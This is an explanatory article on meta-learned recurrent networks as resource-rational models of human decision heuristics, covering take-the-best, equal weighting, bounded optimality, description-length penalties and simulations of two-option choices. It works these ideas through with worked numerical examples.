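# Meta-learned neural networks as resource-rational models of human heuristics

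## Background: heuristics, limited resources and learning to learn

Researchers train meta-learned neural networks on many related tasks so that the networks get better at learning new tasks of the same kind. In recent years cognitive scientists have used these networks as models of human judgement and choice. They limit what a network can store or compute, train it, and compare the strategy it learns with the rules of thumb that people follow. When the two agree, the scientists take this as evidence that the human rule makes good use of limited mental resources. The approach draws on the psychology of heuristics and on a theory of rationality for agents with limited computing power.

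A heuristic is a decision strategy that ignores part of the available information. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) applies the term to both conscious and unconscious processes. A bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correctness, such as a law of probability. A heuristic need not produce a bias, and whether a judgement counts as biased depends on the standard the researcher chooses.

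### One choice, three strategies

Someone has to choose between two films for the evening. Film A has a high rating on a website the viewer trusts. Film B has no such rating, but the viewer knows its director, it has won an Oscar, and a friend recommends it. (The example comes, without the friend, from Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*.) Psychologists call each of these features a cue: a feature of an option that helps to predict which option is better. The validity of a cue is its success rate. Among pairs where one film has the feature and the other lacks it, it is the share in which the film with the feature turns out better. Suppose the viewer's past evenings give these figures:

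| Cue | Validity | Weight | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 0.95 | 2.9 | yes | no |
| Known director | 0.80 | 1.4 | no | yes |
| Oscar | 0.70 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| Friend's recommendation | 0.60 | 0.4 | no | yes |

A weighted sum uses every cue in the table. Each weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, ln(v / (1 − v)) for a validity v. Film A scores 2.9 and film B scores 1.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.6, so the viewer narrowly prefers film A. If the cues are independent given which film is better, no other way of combining them is more accurate. A model that makes the statistically best use of all the information under such assumptions is called an ideal observer.

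Equal weighting adds up all the cues, giving each the same weight. Three cues favor film B and one favors film A, so this rule chooses film B. The viewer needs to know which film each cue favors, but not how strongly.

Take-the-best requires the order of the cues but not their weights. The viewer checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the films differ, and chooses the film it favours. Here the viewer chooses film A on its rating and never looks at the other three cues. If both films had high ratings, the viewer would check the director next. The closely related single-cue rule uses only one cue. When cues take continuous values, such as average ratings of 7.9 and 7.4, two options almost always differ on the first cue, so take-the-best almost always stops there.

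In the table, every weight is larger than all the weights below it combined. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. With these weights, take-the-best and the weighted sum agree on every pair of films, but a small change can end this agreement. If the validity of the rating falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its weight drops to 2.2. Film B then has the higher weighted sum, while take-the-best still picks film A.

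### Errors, fitted tools or savings

Psychologists hold three main positions on what we can learn about people from the heuristics they use. The one that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in the 1970s is that heuristics are chiefly a source of error. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told some participants that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the law of probability for updating beliefs on evidence, the odds for any one sketch should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.44, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Both groups gave a probability of 0.5 even when a sketch contained no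 useful information, although people who had no sketch at all used the proportions correctly. Tversky and Kahneman attributed these results to people judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype.

Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, but their experiments documented the failures, and the phrase "heuristics and biases" came to stand for a list of human shortcomings. Such a list predicts little. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) complain in *Resource-rational analysis* that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to say in advance which one a person will use in a new situation.

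Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators see heuristics as tools suited to particular environments. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, call the collection of heuristics an "adaptive toolbox" and its fit to the world "ecological rationality". The main evidence is the less-is-more effect, in which ignoring information makes predictions more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review a comparison across 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while equal weighting and multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases best, but take-the-best and equal weighting predicted new cases more accurately. Binz and colleagues summarise the same study more cautiously, as a draw between take-the-best and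 regression.

Nick Chater and colleagues later compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other complex methods at judging which of two cities has more inhabitants. Take-the-best matched or beat its rivals when the training set held up to about 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind with larger training sets. Brighton then pointed out that Chater's team had scored the methods partly on the training cities, which rewards memorising. When the methods were scored only on new cities, take-the-best led at every sample size.

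Why should throwing information away help? Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard result from statistics:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

In this formula, bias is the gap between the truth and what a method learns on average over many samples. Variance is how much the method's conclusions change from one sample to the next. In their illustration, the true course of temperature over a year is a cubic curve, and the learner sees 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve can never match the truth, but it predicts better than a polynomial of degree ten, which could match it but bends to follow the noise. Take-the-best works in a similar way, because it ignores how the cues depend on one another and so gives a learner with few data less to get wrong.

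Whether it helps to ignore dependencies between cues depends on the environment, and Gigerenzer and Brighton show that it can fail. In one artificial environment with independent, noncompensatory cues, take-the-best has no statistical bias, yet a more laborious version that tracked the dependencies predicted better. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) discusses a theorem about predictors scored by the probability they gave to what actually happened. Averaged over an environment, no predictor does better than Bayesian inference that starts from a correct description of that environment. Less-is-more effects therefore arise against rivals that have to estimate too much from too little data. Someone who already knew the statistics of the environment would gain no accuracy by ignoring cues. In 2018, Paula Parpart and colleagues derived both take-the-best and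 equal weighting as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors.

On the third view, heuristics are good uses of scarce resources. The idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a sensible strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. His best-known example is satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. Gigerenzer's school also traces its ideas to Simon, and the two camps still disagree about whose account is closer to his. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) builds on ecological rationality as the successor to Simon's original idea, and rejects equating bounded rationality with maximising expected utility. The latest book on the resource-rational view is *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* by Lieder, Callaway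 and Griffiths (2026).

The ecological and resource views disagree about what a person should do if thinking took no effort. On the resource view, heuristics merely save effort, so the person should drop them and use all the information, whereas on the ecological view the extra information would do harm, so the person should keep them. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) combines the two positions, arguing that an agent unsure how far to trust its own evidence incurs a penalty for further inference even with unlimited computation, in addition to the ordinary effort of thinking. The distinction matters for any model that has little capacity and also learns from few examples, because a simple strategy in such a model could come from either constraint, and it will not always be possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

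### Rationality for a limited machine

Judging whether a heuristic is a good use of resources requires a definition of "good". The starting point is rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990. The researcher states the goal of a mental ability and the environment it is adapted to, makes as few assumptions as possible about computational limits, derives the best behaviour, and compares it with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again. Researchers have used the method to explain some apparent errors as sensible responses to an environment unlike the laboratory. It cannot explain errors caused by computational limits, because it leaves most of them out.

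Computer scientists had meanwhile met the same problem in machines. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take chess as their example. A perfectly rational player would always choose the move with the best expected result, but no program on an actual computer can do so before the clock runs out. They therefore moved the demand for optimality from actions to programs. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, **E** a set of environments with a probability for each, and V the average score of a program in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

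l\* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L(M).

A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given limited machine can run in a given environment. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament score. The standard makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is.

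Lieder and Griffiths carried the idea over to people, with the brain as the machine and the mind as the program. Optimising a whole lifetime is hopeless as a research method, so they cut life into single decisions and charge each decision for the resources it takes away from the others. The resource-rational heuristic for a brain is then

h\* = argmax { expected utility of the result − expected cost of running h }, over all heuristics h that the brain can execute.

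The cost covers the time and mental resources that h uses. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already done most of the optimization, not that people solve this equation before choosing a film. Because experience is limited too, they expect people's heuristics to be only roughly resource-rational.

The two standards are closely related, and Lieder (2020) describes resource rationality as a translation of Russell and Subramanian's framework into psychology. Bounded optimality means finding the best program that a fixed machine can run, so slowness matters only through its consequences, such as a game lost on time. When researchers apply resource rationality to single decisions, they assign a penalty to resource use and look for the best trade-off between that penalty and decision quality. The two standards can therefore favour different procedures. In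 an example from Russell and Subramanian, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a hard deadline at six seconds, the five-second procedure is best. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05 from the decision's value, the seven-second procedure is best, with a net value of 0.35 against 0.25 for the five-second one. Any claim that a heuristic is optimal "given limited resources" thus depends on which resource the modeller limits, and on whether the limit is a fixed cap or a penalty on use.

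### Learning to learn

Both definitions call for a search through possible strategies. Meta-learning offers a way to do this by training a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In the running example of the 2023 article by Binz and colleagues, a biologist has measured three members of a new insect species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average of the three is 14.3. Suppose that species in general average 10 centimetres, with a known spread between and within species. The best prediction is then about 13.8, slightly closer to that average. A learner that has seen many species can learn this correction from experience, without being told the rule.

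The learner in most of this work is a recurrent neural network. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units, and adjustable weights on the connections between units determine the result. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, combining each new item with its hidden state, a set of numbers carried over from the previous step that serves as memory.

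Learning takes place at two speeds. In the slow, outer process, the researcher repeatedly draws tasks from a task distribution, the population of tasks that serves as the network's environment. For film choices, each task could be a new viewer with unknown tastes. The network receives a pair of films, outputs the probability that the first is better, receives the right answer, and goes on to the next pair. After each batch of tasks, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The researcher then freezes the weights, so only the hidden state changes when the network processes film pairs for a new viewer. Its predictions still improve from pair to pair, because the slow process has shaped the weights so that the network's activity carries out the learning. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this improvement from examples in the input while the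 weights stay fixed. Under suitable conditions, the fast process comes close to the ideal observer for the training environment.

### Where heuristics come from

Earlier theories explained more about what heuristics achieve than about where they come from. Researchers had made some progress on how people choose among heuristics. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn from experience the value of each strategy on each type of problem, where value rises with accuracy and falls with running time. Experiments supported this model over three simpler accounts. But a model of how people choose among strategies assumes that they already have them. In most theories, researchers had specified heuristics such as take-the-best or equal weighting by hand, often after noticing them in people, and experiments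 on when people use such rules had given mixed results.

In 2017, Falk Lieder and colleagues showed that take-the-best can be rational when time is short. Beyond that, Binz and colleagues wrote, very little was known about whether common heuristics make optimal use of limited resources. They proposed to treat discovering and selecting heuristics as one problem. Without giving it a list of heuristics, they trained a recurrent network on choices between pairs of options and penalized its complexity. They varied what information the environment provided about the cues and examined which strategy the trained network followed.

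## Theory: why training yields a near-optimal learner, and what a capacity limit changes

According to statistical theory, training a network on prediction tasks without a complexity penalty pushes it towards Bayesian inference. This gives a baseline for judging the effect of a penalty, which moves the network away from that ideal. Where the network ends up depends on how strong the penalty is and which resource the researcher penalizes.

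### The best possible prediction

In the insect example from the 2023 article by Binz and colleagues, each species has a mean length that the biologist cannot observe. Across species, these means follow a normal distribution centred on 10 centimetres with a standard deviation (SD) of 3. Within a species, individual lengths vary around the species mean with an SD of 2. The three measured insects are 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, with an average of 14.3.

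Bayesian inference weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The biologist's knowledge of species in general has a precision of 1/3² = 0.11, and the three insects together have a precision of 3/2² = 0.75. The best estimate of this species' mean is therefore

(0.11 × 10 + 0.75 × 14.3) / (0.11 + 0.75) = 13.8.

The variance of this estimate is 1/0.86 = 1.16. The next insect will also differ from the mean of its species, which adds a variance of 4. The forecast for the next insect, called the posterior predictive distribution, is therefore normal, with a mean of 13.8 and a variance of 5.16, or an SD of 2.27.

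"Best" here refers to a particular score. A forecaster states a probability for every possible outcome and then loses −ln(P), where P is the probability given to what actually happened. (For a continuous quantity such as length, probability density takes the place of probability.) A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11, and one who gave it 0.01 loses 4.6. The unit is the nat, equal to 1.44 bits. The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that the posterior predictive distribution has the best expected score of all possible forecasts:

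p(next | data) = argmax E[ln q(next | data)], over all forecasts q.

The expectation E covers the whole environment: draw a species at random, then draw its insects.

The proof is short, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use the same argument for whole sequences. Take all the cases in which the first observations match the data. Among them, the next outcome x occurs with probability p(x), which is the posterior predictive distribution. A forecaster who states p loses −Σ p(x) ln p(x) on average, and one who states some other forecast q loses −Σ p(x) ln q(x). The difference is

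KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra expected loss from forecasting q when outcomes follow p. If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a 50 per cent chance loses an extra 0.19 nats per toss on average. The divergence is never negative. Because ln z is at most z − 1, the negative of the divergence, which is the sum of p ln(q/p), is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same, so every other forecast has a higher expected loss than p.

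The theorem concerns average performance, so if a species really is unusually long, the plain average of 14.3 may well predict better than 13.8. The guarantee also fails if the biologist is wrong about species in general. When the description of the environment is right, not knowing which case it faces adds little to the Bayesian forecaster's loss. For example, if the data come from one of 100 equally likely sources, its total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source from the start by at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, however long the sequence.

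### How training leads there

Binz and colleagues get from the theorem to a training procedure by making two substitutions. They search over the forecasts that a recurrent network can produce with some set of weights Θ, instead of over all possible forecasts. And they replace the exact expectation with an average over N sampled tasks:

argmax (1/N) Σ ln q(nextₙ | dataₙ, Θ), over all weights Θ.

For each task, the computer draws a mean length for a species, draws some insects from that species, gives the network all but the last one, and scores its prediction of the last one's length.

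The network learns to correct for the distribution of species means even though it never receives a species' true mean, and Ortega and colleagues explain why. Among millions of training species, there will be a group whose first three insects measured about 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. In about 70 per cent of this group, the true mean lies below 14.3, the average of the three measurements, because species that average near 10 centimetres are more common than species that average near 18. Across the whole group, the fourth insects average 13.8 centimetres with an SD of 2.27. The network has to give the same forecast for every species in the group, and the forecast with the best score is the distribution of those fourth insects. Drawing the tasks at random already weights these outcomes as Bayes' rule would, so the network only has to fit them.

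Researchers call this amortised inference because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the result in the same terms. The procedure also needs no formula for the environment. Nobody could write an equation for how real insect lengths depend on climate, genetics and age, but a large database of measured species would be enough for training.

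While processing a sequence, the network must keep everything from the past that bears on the next prediction. For the insects, this is their number and total length, and for a coin of unknown bias, it is the counts of heads and tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best forecast of the probability of heads after t tosses is (heads + 1) / (t + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on such coins and plotted its hidden states. The states formed a grid with one point for each combination of counts, closely resembling the diagram the theory predicts.

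### Two provisos

The network must be able to express the Bayesian solution, and training must find it. Binz and colleagues consider the first requirement a minor worry because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. The network also needs enough memory to hold the relevant facts and a suitable form of output. For example, a network that outputs only a centre and a standard deviation cannot express a forecast with two peaks. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the best weights, so the case for training rests on experiments.

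Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 kinds of task with known optimal solutions, ten of them prediction tasks and four of them bandit tasks. In the bandit tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying both against staying with the better one. They trained ten networks on each kind of task, and the trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

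Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of a Bayesian forecaster. A Bayesian coin forecaster is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal. The networks seem to have had different states for some such sequences, and so to have stored more information than they needed. Ordinary training doesn't penalize this extra storage. Mikulik and colleagues add that strong pressure towards simplicity can leave a network with too few states to represent the Bayesian solution. A researcher who penalizes complexity creates this limitation on purpose.

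The match with Bayesian inference weakens as tasks get harder. Binz (2021), in *Principles of Human Learning*, trained networks to predict a number from several cues whose weights changed from task to task, with ten observations per task. With two cues, the networks did as well as the exact Bayesian learner, and with four they fell only slightly short. With eight cues, they did not match it after 2.5 million training steps. The shortfall could come from too little capacity or from imperfect training. This ambiguity is a problem for psychology, because a poorly trained network may depart from Bayesian inference in the same way as one that uses limited resources well. Models of human choice in this line of work mostly use four cues or fewer, where the unrestricted network is a reasonable approximation of the ideal observer.

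### A price on description length

Bounded meta-learned inference (BMI), the model that Binz and colleagues built for choices such as the one between two films, adds a charge to the training objective. The network no longer has a single fixed value for each weight. Training instead produces a probability distribution q over the weights, with a centre and a spread for each. A second distribution over the weights, the prior p, stays fixed from the outset. Training then minimises

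expected prediction loss + β × KL(q ‖ p).

The prediction loss is the same as before, summed over the ten choices in a task and averaged over tasks and over weights drawn from q. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and Binz and colleagues interpret it as the network's description length, the number of bits or nats needed to specify its weights. β sets the size of the penalty on description length. With β = 0.01, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction loss by at least 0.01 nats. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and the result is the unrestricted meta-learned model. Binz and colleagues trained networks at six positive values of β, from 0.0003 to 0.1.

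The penalty on description length applies to the network that works out how to weigh the cues, not directly to the cue weights it settles on for a particular viewer. A simple network might in principle produce four different weights, and a complicated one might produce four equal weights. Simulation is therefore needed to find out whether a short description leads to simple choice rules, and the answer depends on the environment. The search for a good trade-off takes place entirely in training, so the finished network does no optimising when it chooses.

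### Why the KL divergence counts as a length

A divergence between two distributions can be read as a message length because of the bits-back argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp put forward in 1993. In Binz's explanation, a sender wants to transmit data to a receiver, and both know the architecture of a network and the prior over its weights. The sender can transmit a set of weights, followed by whatever corrections the receiver needs where the network's predictions are wrong. An efficient code uses −log₂(P) bits for something with probability P, so weights that are more likely under the prior take fewer bits to send.

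Sending exact weights wastes bits, however, if many nearby values would do equally well. Suppose a network has one weight and the prior makes 1,024 values equally likely, so that sending one exact value takes 10 bits. Suppose also that 64 neighbouring values predict equally well, and that the sender has a second, unrelated message to deliver. The sender uses the first six bits of that message to pick one of the 64 values, then transmits the chosen value in 10 bits. The receiver decodes the weight and the data, runs the same training procedure on the data, and finds the same 64 values. The receiver can then work out the six bits of the second message from which value the sender picked. Since six of the ten bits carried the second message, the weight itself took only four.

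The KL divergence is also log₂(1024/64) = 4 bits. In general, the sender uses −log₂ p(Θ) bits to send the weights and recovers −log₂ q(Θ) of them, and the average difference is KL(q ‖ p). A weight that has to be exact takes more bits than one that may vary widely.

Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, describe the divergence as a hypothetical lower bound on storage, since nobody actually stores the networks this way. The description length also depends on the chosen architecture and prior, because a network that is easy to describe in one format may be hard to describe in another. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is a more general measure, but no procedure can compute it in all cases. Binz and colleagues regard their measure as a practical substitute.

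### A prior that switches weights off

BMI uses a prior that favours networks with few connections. Each weight is a centre μ multiplied by random noise:

weight = μ × ξ, where ξ is normal with mean 1 and variance α.

The prior gives equal probability to every order of magnitude, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. As a result, the charge for a weight depends on its relative precision, α, and not on its size. By the approximation that Binz and colleagues use, a weight with noise of 1 per cent costs 5.2 nats and one with noise of 10 per cent costs 2.9. If the noise is as large as the weight itself, the cost falls to 0.4, and with ten times as much noise it is close to zero. (This prior does not add up to one over all possible weights, so only differences in length have a meaning. The figures here count from a weight that is pure noise.)

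Training therefore increases the noise to reduce the description length. But a large weight with a lot of noise makes the network's predictions worse. Training can avoid this by shrinking μ to zero, because zero times any noise is still zero. The connection then does no harm and adds nothing to the description length. Training keeps a connection only if it improves the predictions by more than β times the description length it adds, so few connections remain when β is large. Binz and Endres used a different prior with a similar effect, the horseshoe, which concentrates probability near zero but still allows a few large weights.

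### What the price does to the insect forecast

Suppose a network ignores the measured insects altogether. The best it can do is to give the forecast for species in general, centred on 10 centimetres with a variance of 3² + 2² = 13, or an SD of 3.61. Averaged over species, this costs it ln(3.61/2.27) = 0.46 nats on the fourth insect, compared with the Bayesian forecast. (For the species in the example, whose insects are well above 10 centimetres, the expected cost is 0.71.)

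To use the data, the network needs connections that read in the insects' lengths and carry them forward, and these connections add to its description length. If training counts only the forecast for the fourth insect, using the data is worthwhile as long as β times the added description length is below 0.46. At β = 0.01, the network can add up to 46 nats, enough for about 15 weights with 10 per cent noise. At β = 0.1, it can add only 4.6 nats, enough for one such weight.

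Training usually scores every prediction in a sequence, in which case the data improve three predictions, by 0.33 nats on the second insect, 0.42 on the third and 0.46 on the fourth. The limits rise to 121 nats at β = 0.01 and 12 nats at β = 0.1, so longer tasks justify more complex learners at the same β.

A network can also use part of the information. It might predict the plain average and ignore the information about species in general, which gives 14.3 with an SD of 2.31 and adds only 0.02 nats of loss. Or it might use only the latest insect, 15 centimetres long, and correct towards 10, which gives 13.5 with an SD of 2.60 and adds 0.14 nats. The table compares the strategies on the fourth insect. The losses follow from the example, but the description lengths are invented for illustration. The last four columns show the total of loss and charge, with the lowest in bold.

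| Strategy | Extra loss | Extra length (invented) | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian forecast | 0 | 13 | **0** | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.30 |
| Plain average | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Latest insect only | 0.14 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | **0.29** | 0.64 |
| Ignore the insects | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.46** |

As β rises, the best strategy drops one piece of information after another, starting with the one that contributes least relative to its length. At β = 0.01 the best strategy is already a heuristic in the sense defined earlier, because it ignores what the biologist knows about other species. With other description lengths, the best strategy would change at different values of β, and some strategies might never be best.

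Results are harder to check when β is positive. At β = 0, researchers can compare the network with the exact Bayesian solution. No formula gives the best network for a positive β, so they cannot tell directly whether training has found it. Binz and colleagues started each limited network from a trained unrestricted one, gradually raised β over the first half of the million training steps, and report that the loss had converged by the end. That is reassuring, but training can also converge on a good network that isn't the best one.

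The meaning of β is also ambiguous. At β = 1 the objective is a standard one in approximate Bayesian statistics, where p describes beliefs about the weights before any data and q describes beliefs afterwards. Binz and Endres point out that other values of β have the same effect as changing the amount of data. With N data points, the best q at a given β is the one that approximate Bayesian inference would reach at β = 1 from N/β data points, so raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 is equivalent to cutting the network's experience to a tenth. A person whose choices fit a network with a high β may have little capacity for storing strategies or may have met few problems of that kind. Binz and Endres leave separating these two explanations to future work.

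### Other resources, other optima

Most resource-rational models penalize the resources used to run a procedure, whereas BMI penalizes description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. Binz and colleagues take this distinction from the information theorist Thomas Cover, who separated the bits needed to implement an algorithm from the time, space or effort needed to execute it. For example, a table that lists the right answer for every possible set of insects is very long but quick to use, while the instruction "add up all the lengths and divide" is short but takes longer to carry out the more insects there are.

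Researchers have limited at least four other resources:

- **Hidden units.** Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues made networks smaller, which restricts how much they can carry from one step to the next.
- **Computation time.** Lieder and colleagues charge for running time, as in the models described earlier. The method is very general, but the researcher has to design a suitable cost for each problem.
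- **Samples.** Some models approximate Bayesian inference by drawing random guesses from the distribution of possible answers. Fewer guesses take less time and give a rougher answer.
- **Bits per stored stimulus.** Models based on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, limit how precisely a person can store what they have seen. Related models charge for departing from a default behaviour.

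These limits are partly linked in a neural network. BMI's network has 128 hidden units and 3 × 128² = 49,152 weights on the connections among them. Halving the number of units would leave 12,288 of these weights, so a smaller network also tends to have a shorter description. But a network with a short description need not have few units, because a penalty on description length can remove most of the connections and leave many units in use.

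But each limit leads to a different best answer, even in the insect example. The limits in the table below are again illustrative, and every learner performs as well as its limit allows.

| Limited resource | Limit | Best forecast for the fourth insect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 (SD 2.27) |
| Hidden units | Nothing carried over from one insect to the next | 13.5 (SD 2.60) |
| Description length | Price so high that no connection pays | 10.0 (SD 3.61) |
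| Computation time | 0.06 nats for each insect considered | 13.3 (SD 2.37) |
| Samples | One random guess at the species' mean | 13.8 on average, with guesses scattered by an SD of 1.08 |
| Bits per stored stimulus | Memory adds noise with an SD of 2 to each length | 13.3 on average (SD 2.46) |

The learner that is penalised for time stops after two insects. The first improves the forecast by 0.33 nats and the second by 0.09, but the third would add only 0.04, less than the penalty for the time it takes. The learner with a noisy memory uses all three insects but gives them less weight, so its estimate stays closer to 10 centimetres. The learner that relies on one random guess has no systematic error, but gives a different answer each time.

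A single matching prediction is weak evidence about which resource is scarce. The time-limited learner and the noisy-memory learner both predict about 13.3 centimetres, but for different reasons. To tell them apart, an experimenter could change the third insect from 15 to 20 centimetres. The time-limited learner does not use the third insect, so it would still predict 13.3, while the noisy-memory learner's average prediction would rise to 14.6.

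## Simulations of choosing between two options

Binz and colleagues ran simulations in three environments. Penalizing description length led to the single-cue rule in one, equal weighting in another, and neither in the third.

### The task

Each task consists of ten choices between two options, such as ten pairs of films for one viewer. Every film has four cues with continuous values, and its worth to the viewer is a weighted sum of the cues plus noise:

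y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + ε.

For each viewer, the computer draws four cue weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1 and uses them for all ten choices. A weight can be negative, since some viewers may dislike films by famous directors. The network receives the cues and, after each prediction, the right answer, but not the weights or the worth of a film.

Only the differences between the films matter. If x is the list of four differences and σ the SD of the noise in each film's worth, film A is better with probability

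Φ( w·x / (√2 σ) ),

where w·x is the weighted sum of the differences and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a sum of zero into a probability of 0.5.

Binz and colleagues wanted the cues to be partly redundant, as they often are in life, so they drew new correlations between the cues for every task, with an SD of 0.38. To make the choices uncertain, they set σ so that the ideal observer picks the better option 85 per cent of the time on the tenth trial. Continuous cues also make it easier to tell a person who uses the single-cue rule from an ideal observer. With cues that are only high or low, an experimenter would need about four times as many tasks to do so.

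### The network

The model is a gated recurrent network, in which adjustable gates control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. After each choice, it receives five numbers: the four cue differences and the right answer. By the published equations, 1,920 connections carry this input to the hidden units, 49,152 run among the 128 hidden units, and 1,024 lead to the output, for a total of 52,096 connections in a problem with four unknown cue weights. An unrestricted network of this width nearly matches the exact Bayesian learner with four cues, so width does not limit the model's performance. All 128 units are available at every value of β, which changes only the penalty on description length.

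The network does not choose a film directly. It puts out eight numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each cue weight, which together describe a belief about the viewer's taste. A fixed formula then combines this belief with the next pair of films:

P(A is better) = Φ( μ·x / √(2σ² + Σ sᵢ²xᵢ²) ).

Suppose σ is 1 and the films differ on only two cues, with film A one unit higher on the first and film B one unit higher on the second. If the weights on these cues have means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.7, the network's probability that film A is better is 0.61. If both standard deviations were 0, it would be 0.64, so uncertainty about the viewer's taste moves the prediction towards 0.5.

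Binz chose this output because it makes the strategy easy to read off, but it also restricts what the network can discover. Every strategy it can express is a weighted sum, with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 for equal weighting and 1, 0, 0, 0 for the single-cue rule. The network receives all four cues at once, so it cannot check one cue, then another, and stop, as take-the-best does. "Discovering a heuristic" therefore means that training settles on one of these two sets of weights, which the network could express from the start but which are not marked as special during training.

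Binz and colleagues trained separate networks for each environment. Each training step used 32 tasks, so a million steps exposed a network to 32 million viewers and 320 million choices. To test a finished network, the researchers froze it and averaged its predictions over 100 random draws of its connection weights.

### A number for how unequal the weights are

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. Binz and colleagues applied it to the absolute values of the cue weights. For four cues it is

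G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 × 4 × Σᵢ wᵢ).

Take the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The six pairs differ by 2, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which makes 10, or 20 when each pair counts in both directions. The weights add up to 8, so G = 20 / (2 × 4 × 8) = 0.31. Some other values for comparison:

| Cue weights | Strategy | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Equal weighting | 0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | Weighted sum | 0.31 |
| 2.9, 1.4, 0.8, 0.4 | Weighted sum from the film example | 0.37 |
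| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Two cues, equally weighted | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Single-cue rule | 0.75 |

With four cues, the coefficient can be at most 0.75. A strategy that relied entirely on the least important cue would also score 0.75, so the coefficient cannot show whether the network picked the right cue. To check this, Binz and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each heuristic's predictions and the network's, which is small when the two agree. Each heuristic has one adjustable weight, which it learns from the feedback. When the ranking of the cues is known, the single-cue rule applies its weight to the top-ranked cue.

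### Three environments

In the first environment, the computer sorts the cues by the absolute size of their weights, so the first input is always the most important cue for that viewer. The network has ample opportunity to learn this ordering during training. The signs of the weights remain unknown, so a high value on the first cue may count for or against a film.

In the second environment, the network has information about the directions of the cues but not their ranking. The computer reverses any cue that is negatively related to a film's worth, so a higher value is always better, and the order of the cues is now arbitrary. In the third environment, the network has information about neither the ranking nor the directions.

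Binz and colleagues analysed the cue weights of networks trained with β = 0.01. When the cue ranking was known, the Gini coefficients were close to their maximum throughout the ten trials, which means that the network based its decisions on a single cue. When the cue directions were known, the coefficients were consistently close to zero, which means that it weighted the cues equally. The second measure, divergence, led to the same conclusions. It was much smaller for the single-cue rule when the ranking was known, and for equal weighting when the directions were known.

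No heuristic appeared in the third environment. The Gini coefficients ranged from one extreme to the other, and the network's predictions were about equally far from both heuristics. The network used weighted combinations of several cues, which varied from viewer to viewer. Binz also notes that, at the same β, the network was substantially less accurate than in the other two environments.

The third result makes the other two more convincing. In the third environment, the cue weights stayed complex even though the architecture and the penalty on description length were the same. The heuristics therefore depend on the information available to the network about the cues, not only on the modeller's built-in preference for simplicity.

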